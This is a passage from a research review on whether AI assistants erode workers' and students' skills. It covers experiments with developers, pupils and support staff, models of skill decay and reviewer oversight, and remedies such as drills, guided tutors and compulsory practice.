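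The experiment can't show that asking for explanations helps, because the developers chose how to use the assistant. Somebody who already half understands this kind of programming can ask a conceptual question and fix her own mistakes, while somebody who is lost will keep pasting in error messages. The developers who used the assistant most for debugging were the slowest and did worst on the quiz, as one would expect if they had been struggling from the start. The groups are also tiny, and the researchers divided the patterns of use into better and worse ones by quiz score, which guarantees a gap between the two sets. To test whether explanations help, researchers would have to decide at random who asks for them.

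In a smaller comparison, developers who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it, so just spending longer on the code doesn't seem to teach much.

### When an agent edits the code

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to do more harm than a chat assistant, since users do even less themselves with an agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of help by having 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some students used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

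The students with the agent produced better pages in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features using only the limited chatbot. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

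Reviewing the agent's edits didn't make up for this. Students who accepted changes one file at a time understood more than those who accepted everything (78% against 62%), but they still scored below the chatbot group's average. They also tended to know more about web programming already. The study measured how well students understood one program and didn't test whether they gained skills they could use on the next.

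The difference can last beyond the session. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) studied 55 first-year students who wrote short C programs with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs, against 69% for the search group, but recalled less about the work immediately afterwards (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Both groups forgot very little over those two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less during the task rather than forgotten it faster. Some questions were about details of the submitted code, which people naturally remember better if they wrote it.

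### Giving up sooner

An assistant may also make people less willing to struggle with a problem. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first two, people worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, alone or with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The third experiment used reading comprehension. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers.

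| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI (AI group / others) | Skipped (AI group / others) | Gap in solving, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and 6 of the 191 with AI. In the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before anybody had AI, and the gap between the groups shrank by more than half. The difference in skipping problems was then small enough to be due to chance.

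Even if people would have solved every problem they skipped, the extra skipping explains only about half of the gap in each experiment, and wrong answers account for the rest. The group without AI had just had more practice, and the AI group may also have tried less hard on the problems they attempted.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without AI. This looks like the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's developers, and here there is a clear sign of self-selection. People who had the assistant but reported not using it solved 89%, far more than the group without AI, though both had practised unaided. The assistant can hardly explain that difference. These people were probably more capable or more determined, and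 a pretest of three easy fraction problems was too crude to identify them.

### An unrestricted assistant and a guided tutor at school

The best evidence that an assistant's design matters comes from a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which randomised the kind of help pupils received. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the location, a high school in Turkey, and describes the procedure. In sessions covering about 15% of the mathematics curriculum, all pupils first practised with their notes and textbook. Some also had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, and others had a GPT-4 tutor with instructions, written with teachers' input, that were meant to protect learning. All pupils then took an exam without help.

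During practice, the ordinary assistant raised grades by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. This 17% is relative, unlike Shen and Tamkin's 17 points. If the pupils without AI averaged 60, those who had used the ordinary assistant would have averaged about 50. The tutor group did about as well on the exam as the pupils without AI, so the safeguards removed most of the harm, but the tutor didn't raise exam scores. The pupils who had copied answers didn't think they had learned less.

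Wrong answers may account for some of the damage. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most pupils asked the ordinary assistant for the answer, and it was right only 51% of the time, so those who copied from it were often practising mistakes. But wrong answers can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant in Liu and colleagues' experiments had the correct solutions and people still did worse afterwards.

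Pupils and junior engineers can both hand in finished work without understanding it, but their situations differ. A pupil's practice sheet is only useful for teaching, so a school loses nothing by withholding the answers. An engineer's employer needs the code, and a tutor that makes her work it out herself delays it. She also has more reason to understand the code, since she may have to repair it next month, and she can connect it to things she already knows. The 17% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to a workplace, but the experiments with developers and students suggest that engineers may well also learn less when they ask for finished work.

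### Workers who kept what they learned

The most encouraging evidence comes from an actual job. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer service staff whose software suggested replies during customer chats. The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15% on average, and newcomers gained most. The researchers then looked at outages, when the suggestions stopped for between a few minutes and a few hours.

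During outages, the workers' chats were still roughly 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the tool, which suggests that they had learned from it rather than merely relied on it. Workers who had used the tool for one month before an outage were hardly faster than they had been at the start, while those who had used it for three months were clearly faster.

These estimates are noisy, and the growth of the effect over time is more persuasive than its size. Outages were rare and didn't necessarily happen at random, so the customers who wrote in during them may have had simpler problems. That may explain the otherwise odd finding that the time saved looks larger during outages than on normal days (10% to 15%). The researchers also couldn't tell whether individual chats ended with the problem solved, so a shorter chat doesn't necessarily mean better service.

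Workers who had followed the suggestions most closely in their first month improved during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. Among developers, relying on the assistant went with learning less. The support staff, however, could learn from each suggested reply how a good colleague might handle the customer, and they saw at once from the customer's response whether it worked. They also had to decide each time whether to use the suggestion, and on average they used only 38%. Even when there was no outage, the software offered nothing in 30% to 40% of chats, so they kept working unaided in those. An engineer who lets an agent resolve incidents overnight sees no examples or feedback, makes no decisions and gets no unaided practice.

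An experiment with office work also found no harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 Argentine adults diagnosed a business problem from several documents and wrote to their boss about it, with or without a GPT-4.1 assistant. Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. The people who had used AI did no worse, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with an advantage of 1.24 on the main task, when they had the assistant. The result shows that they had understood the problem, but the experiment didn't test whether they could diagnose a new one.

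### What would reconcile the results

How much people learn depends a good deal on the kind of help they get. Assistants that hand over finished answers tend to harm learning, while hints, examples and feedback tend to have a neutral or positive effect. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues (not the team behind the incident registry) in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI judged and guided their attempts. They improved by about one standard deviation. Most engineers now do the reverse with agents, checking work that the agent has done.

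Effort also matters when people learn with an assistant. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the amount of help people got from the effort they kept up. They had 124 adults solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could give up a few points to reveal part of the solution. The share of time people spent thinking before asking for help predicted how much they improved. The number of requests they made didn't, once the researchers allowed for effort and initial ability. Cruces and colleagues likewise found that people who used the assistant heavily did much better on the later questions only if they had also worked hard on the task.

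In both studies people chose how much effort to make, so those who worked harder may simply have been better learners. Wu and colleagues did randomise the price of help, but the evidence from that comparison is weaker. People with cheap help improved by 1.32 correctly placed objects a minute, compared with 1.95 for those with no help, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Fan concludes similarly that who does the thinking is a strong candidate explanation for outcomes in the wider literature, but that researchers have only randomised what help people were offered, not who did the thinking.

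Leaving everything to the learner also has drawbacks. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, which Fan also describes, students' odds of revising their work were about three times as high after direct feedback as after prompts that only told them to reflect. A newcomer who is completely stuck may need to see the answer.

The timing of the test doesn't fully explain the mixed results. Most of the harmful results come from tests taken within minutes, so the harm might be temporary. But the gap that Bergh and colleagues found was still there after two days, and in a trial by Barcaui that Fan cites, students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Benefits can also last. Fan reports that in an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard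 deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. An early test can also miss slow learning, as a test after one month would have done with the customer service staff.

### From an hour to a career

The three programming experiments followed people for two days at most. Shen and Tamkin's quiz also doesn't show what share of the learning the AI group missed, because nobody took it without first doing the tasks. The AI group scored 50% and the others 67%. If developers who hadn't done the tasks would score 30%, the AI group gained 20 points and the others 37, so the AI group missed nearly half of the learning. If those developers would score zero, the AI group missed a quarter.

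The experiments also don't show how such losses add up. A developer who learns half as much from each task but completes twice as many might learn just as much overall. She might also fall further behind each year, because she can't follow the harder tasks that build on the earlier ones. Some of the gap may not matter, since a developer who needs Trio again in a year can learn it then. Everyone in the experiments also got the same task, whereas in a company the assistant may take over the simple faults that newcomers used to practise on. Losing that practice could matter more than how much they learn from each fault.

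Longer-term records exist mainly for students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) follows a commercial learning platform for nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. According to Fan's summary, students spent less time on the kinds of problem that AI can solve and did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained, while their unsupervised scores rose. The study did not control who used AI, so other changes in those years could have contributed. An employer who sees only finished work could miss a similar loss of learning, because that work, like the unsupervised tests, can be done with AI.

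The problem with a longer experiment is that the assistants change before it ends. *StudentBench* (2026), which found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on questions from an American graduate admissions test, gives this as one reason for not checking whether the gains lasted for months. A five-year study of junior engineers that began today would measure the effects of a tool that was no longer in use by the time the study ended.

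## Which skills are worth keeping, and how can they be kept?

The skills most worth keeping are those people need suddenly, when the assistant can't help and every hour of delay is expensive. Diagnosing an outage is one of them, but remembering the exact wording of a command usually isn't. Short, frequent practice is the best-supported remedy for skill loss, though almost all the evidence comes from medicine and aviation. Most other remedies are supported only by opinion or short experiments.

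### Why some loss is harmless

Tools have always made skills obsolete. Margondai and colleagues give the example of writing, which Plato condemned for much the same reasons people now worry about AI. Hardly anybody today thinks literacy made people worse thinkers. Most programmers can't write the machine instructions their code turns into, but this rarely matters because the compilers that translate it are very reliable.

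People who use an AI assistant may also do better work. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, point out that handing over part of a task can free attention for the rest and even improve memory for new material. In their view, the harm depends on whether people hand over the work that was supposed to teach them.

Practising a skill by hand also leads to more mistakes when the assistant is more accurate than the engineer. For example, if an assistant gets 4% of its answers wrong and an engineer working alone gets 10% wrong, each task she does by hand for practice is 2.5 times as likely to go wrong. This is a good reason to practise on copies of a system and to practise only some skills.

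The comparison with older tools is imperfect, because a compiler is almost always available, is almost never wrong, and does the same job every day. An AI assistant can be unavailable, wrong or faced with an unfamiliar problem, and those three situations are the main reasons for people to keep their skills.

An assistant may be unavailable because its provider has an outage, or because the network fault that engineers are trying to fix has also cut them off from it. If it is wrong, somebody has to know enough to notice. If the fault is new, the assistant has no similar incident to draw on, and its advice is likely to be at its worst when engineers have the least to compare it with. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a software team whose policy is that experienced staff will review changes whenever the automated checker is down. The policy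 doesn't establish that those staff can still recognise the errors.

### A test for choosing

A team can compare the yearly cost of lacking a skill with the yearly cost of practising it. Let n be the number of times a year that somebody will need the skill without the assistant, h the hours lost each time because nobody has it, c the cost of each hour, and k the yearly cost of practice. If practice would prevent the whole delay, the skill is worth keeping when

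n × h × c > k

The delay, h, lasts until somebody relearns the skill, outside help arrives or the assistant comes back, whichever happens first. The table applies the test to three skills in a team of five, using invented figures.

| Skill | n | h | c | Yearly loss without it | Yearly cost of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a payment outage | 0.5 | 8 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $24,000 |
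| Restoring a database from a backup | 0.1 | 24 | $30,000 | $72,000 | $4,800 |
| Writing database queries from memory | 50 | 0.2 | $100 | $1,000 | $25,000 |

The team would need the third skill far more often than the others, but can let that skill lapse because anyone can look up the wording in a few minutes. The team would need to restore a database only once in ten years, but that skill is worth keeping because an emergency is a bad time to learn it.

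Practice won't prevent the whole delay. If it halves the eight hours in the first row, it saves $60,000 a year, still more than it costs. The result depends more on the estimate of n. If engineers have to diagnose a payment outage unaided only once in 20 years, the yearly loss is $12,000 and practice for all five costs more than it saves, though practice for two of them, at $9,600, might still be worthwhile.

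Relearning has to start before the team needs the skill, so a plan to retrain people later is not enough. Suppose new training takes four months to have any effect and the team loses 10% of its skill every month. By Gan and Gan's accounting, the team would have to start with 1.37 times the skill it needs, because three monthly losses of 10% reduce 1.37 to about 1.

Skills fade at very different rates. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, emergency airway skills decline four to six months after training and keyhole surgery skills after six to eight months, while dialysis catheter insertion skills last more than a year. Most of the studies tested novices or recent graduates, and their findings on how much skill people lose differed. This report has no comparable figures for diagnosing software faults,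 so a team would have to test its own engineers.

### Better assistants and weaker reviewers

If an assistant improves while its reviewers get worse, the number of errors that reach customers can rise or fall. The share of answers that are wrong and that reviewers miss is e × (1 − d), where e is the share of answers that are wrong and d is the share of those that reviewers catch.

| Wrong answers | Share caught | Wrong answers that slip through |
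|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 60% | 1.6% |
| 4% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 40% | 2.4% |

With the better assistant, customers benefit as long as reviewers still catch more than half of the errors. The break-even catch rate is 1 − 0.02/e, where e is the assistant's error rate, so it falls as the assistant improves. At an error rate of 2% it reaches zero, and customers would be no worse off than before even if reviewers caught nothing.

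This argument for not worrying holds only for average errors on ordinary work. Suppose a new kind of fault appears, on which the assistant is wrong 30% of the time. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors would miss wrong answers in 6% of all cases, compared with 15% for reviewers at the break-even point of 50%. Because the two teams did equally well on ordinary days, their records would not have shown this difference.

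The reviewers' decline may also be deliberate. Gan and Gan model an organisation that expects its people to lose skill and chooses how much practice to pay for. When the automated checker improves, each extra unit of human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker works, so the organisation pays for less practice. In a numerical illustration, they compare a less informative checker with a more informative one:

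| | Less informative checker | More informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught while it works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

At those rates, the more informative checker leads to more missed errors overall only if at least 19% of the work arrives while the checker is down. The real threshold would be higher, because people in the illustration start relearning at once and the gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods. An organisation that cares only about its average results is therefore right to take the more informative checker and cut back on practice, but one that can't tolerate a disastrous first few hours has to set a minimum level of skill. In the illustration, keeping enough skill to catch half of the errors during any interruption adds about 15% to costs with the more informative checker.

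Reviewers can get part of the benefit more easily by flagging anything slightly suspicious during an interruption. If this raises false alarms from 5% to 20%, they catch 50.6% of errors at the start instead of 21.5%. All of these numbers come from a model, not from measurements, but a team could measure its own by planting errors and switching the checker off.

### A model of skill decay

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, offer a simple model of how AI use wears down a skill. S is a worker's skill, measured by what she can produce without AI. M is the most she could reach with full practice, u is the share of work in which she uses AI, and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. Her skill changes at the rate

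dS/dt = κ(1 − u)(M − S) − κuS

The first term is learning from the work she does herself, which slows as her skill approaches M, and the second is forgetting. Together they simplify to κ[M(1 − u) − S], so her skill settles at M(1 − u). If she uses AI for half of her work, she ends up with half of her potential. With κ at 0.3 a year, if she started at full skill, she would have 87% of it left after one year and 61% after five.

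Her output depends on both her skill and the tool:

output = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, β is how much the user's judgment adds to that contribution, and γ is how quickly the value of additional AI use falls, since people hand over the easiest tasks first. Suppose M, α, β and γ are all 1, and whoever decides how much the user relies on AI discounts future output by 10% a year. The best choice for that decision-maker is to use AI for 12.5% of the work. Output rises by 11% at first, then falls as the user's skill fades. After about seven years it drops below the level without AI, and it eventually settles 1.6% below that level. A decision-maker who foresees this can still choose it, because the gain comes first and later losses are discounted.

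In the same model, the loss of skill doesn't always matter. If α is 1.5 instead of 1, she uses AI more and her skill falls further, to 62.5% of its potential, but her output ends up about 5% higher than it would have been without AI.

Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. The result that half the practice leads to half the skill is built into the equation, and Caosun and Aral chose the value of κ for illustration. The model assumes that workers learn nothing from using AI, which doesn't fit the customer service staff who stayed faster during outages. It also includes only one kind of skill, whereas airline pilots kept their hand-flying skills much better than their navigation skills. The AI in the model never fails, so the model leaves out emergencies, which are the main reason for keeping many skills.

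Other models change some of these assumptions. In Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong's *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), more assistance can lower long-run productivity if skills fade quickly, but this is unlikely for foundational skills that hardly fade. In Huang and Vishnoi's *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), people rely on AI more when it does better than they do, so those who start weak practise less and fall further behind, while those who start strong keep practising. Two similar beginners can end up at opposite extremes, and more of them end up at the bottom when the AI is more capable. Huang and Vishnoi's model illustrates what could happen, and they haven't fitted it to real workers.

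### Regular work without AI

Companies have plenty of ideas for AI-free work but little evidence that they work. In the Boston Consulting Group article *When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills*, Goel, Martin and Kaffe (2026) describe an Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of every month and an American telecoms company that is introducing a yearly three-day hackathon without AI. Martin also recommends a week without AI every quarter, according to The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026). Hümmer and colleagues suggest alternating between aided and unaided work. These are all opinions or descriptions, and none includes measurements of whether people's skills lasted longer. The bank's sessions, which include case discussions and briefings, would probably do little for an engineer's ability to read logs.

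Research on pilots provides some indirect support. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. Better pilots may fly by hand more often, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a long career preserves a skill.

A team also has to test people without the assistant, because their work with it is a misleading guide to how well they work alone. In the logic puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who had used AI then placed 0.22 fewer objects a minute on their own than expected from their aided performance, while those who hadn't used it placed 0.15 more than expected from their earlier performance.

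### Drills, and the example of aviation

In an incident drill, somebody breaks a copy of the system, switches the assistant off and has the on-call engineer find the fault. The best evidence that such drills could work comes from resuscitation training. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review, describes a randomised trial by Lin and colleagues with 87 children's health-care staff. One group was to practise chest compressions at least once a month with immediate feedback, and 85% of them did. This group improved within three months and kept the improvement at twelve months. The group with traditional training didn't get better at pressing deeply enough, and got worse at letting the chest rise again between compressions.

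How often to practise is less clear. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students' average practical score fell from 16.3 to 14.8 within two months of a refresher course. *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures* reports that skills lasted 14 months in some studies but had faded by six months in others, and that experts haven't agreed on when to repeat the training.

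Resuscitation is also much the same every time, whereas outages vary. Practice with puzzling instrument readings didn't seem to help the airline pilots, possibly because it was too repetitive. A drill that breaks the database in the same way every month could teach engineers to recognise only that drill. It makes sense to vary the faults and keep them secret from the person on call.

Goel and colleagues also mention companies that plant hallucinations in training exercises to see how employees respond. These exercises give employees practice in checking AI output but not in diagnosis, and the article includes no results.

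Aviation is the usual precedent for deliberate practice. Air France flight 447 stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after a faulty speed reading caused the automation to return control to the crew. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* notes that the accident report listed the lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude among the causes. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include manual flying in normal operations and training. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient and was poorly equipped to find out how often they flew by hand. This history shows that a regulator took the problem seriously, but it provides little evidence of how well the remedy worked.

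Some rules make practice compulsory. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. Nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Every operator also takes a yearly operating test. The test is probably the part most worth copying, because someone can complete the required shifts or landings and still be unable to handle an unfamiliar fault.

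### Assistants that guide, and asking for explanations

An assistant can be set to give hints instead of answers. At school, a guided tutor removed most of the harm that an ordinary chatbot did to exam results. However, Maier and colleagues cite research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. They also note that people may get round the restriction if they have another assistant. An engineer in the middle of an outage would switch to one immediately, and with good reason.

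Maier and colleagues tested ways to encourage people to use less help while keeping full solutions available. In the experiment, 704 people practised adding and multiplying fractions or similar arithmetic, most of them with an assistant that offered guidance but gave the full solution on request. Some saw messages between problems about how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. Others earned more points for using less help. They got ten points for a right answer with no help or only general guidance, and one point if they had asked for the full solution.

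The messages reduced requests for full solutions (odds ratio 0.47) and improved scores on a later test without AI (odds ratio 1.51). Effects of this size would cut requests from half of the solutions to about a third, and raise a test score from 70% to about 78%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome. This is good evidence that a simple reminder can change how people practise. It is weaker evidence about engineers, who have deadlines and may learn to ignore repeated reminders as they do permission prompts.

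Asking AI for explanations is popular, but the evidence that it helps people keep their skills is limited. Developers who asked for explanations learned more in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but they had chosen to ask, so the explanations may not have caused the difference. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) argues for prompting people earlier, while they are still setting goals and dividing up the task for the AI. Early prompting is also sensible for diagnosis, because an engineer who is asked to write down her own first guess has to form one.

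### Protected training for juniors

The energy company Shell has juniors frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a basic analysis before they use AI to refine it. Goel and colleagues report that the juniors ask better questions and progress faster towards independent work, but give no figures or comparison group. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists similar measures, such as requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases unaided before they get access to AI.

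The reasoning behind these measures is plausible. Huang and Vishnoi's model also supports early practice, but that result follows from its assumption that people learn only by working alone. The customer service staff seem to have learned from their tool, so a long ban on the assistant could slow some juniors down. A team could instead have juniors diagnose some simple incidents before seeing the assistant's answer. Nobody seems to have compared this approach with ordinary access to the assistant in a real operations team, although a company with enough juniors could do so in a year.

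### Who pays

Few companies have done much to prevent the loss of skills. In Goel and colleagues' Boston Consulting Group survey of 70 senior executives, half said they already saw deskilling, but only one company in ten had a company-wide strategy or specific measures against it, and a third had never explicitly discussed it. The sample is small and the firm sells advice on such problems, but the lack of action is plausible because employers get faster work now, while the loss comes later and often falls on somebody else.

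Workers bear some of the harm from lost skill. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use nearly twice as high as a worker planning a ten-year career would choose, which leaves her with 14% less skill in the long run. The manager may have left by then, but the worker takes the weaker skill to her next job. Freelancers are probably at greater risk. Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that clients now pay them less to correct AI output than they once paid for original work, so they lose both income and practice and have no employer to train them. This position paper draws on unpublished interviews, so it is better read as a warning than as a measurement of the problem.

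One long-standing reason for employers not to pay for training is that the trained person can leave. Singh and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's argument that workers therefore pay for general training themselves, through lower wages while they learn. They add that a company that can't offer higher pay may compete for staff by offering jobs that build skill. In their model, however, companies have the strongest motive to do this for workers who are already skilled, so it may do little for juniors.

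A company can also lose expertise without noticing. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) points out that savings on wages appear in the accounts whether or not enough people are still learning the work, while the cost of rebuilding lost expertise isn't recorded anywhere. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* makes the same argument about whole economies, which may be counting on future senior experts whom nobody is training.

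Customers bear much of the harm from an outage, which further weakens the employer's motive to pay for practice. In Gan and Gan's illustration, an organisation pays for no practice if it bears less than about 3% to 6% of the harm from missed errors, with the threshold depending on how long interruptions last. Rules can make employers pay for practice, as they have for reactor operators. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but it doesn't specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.
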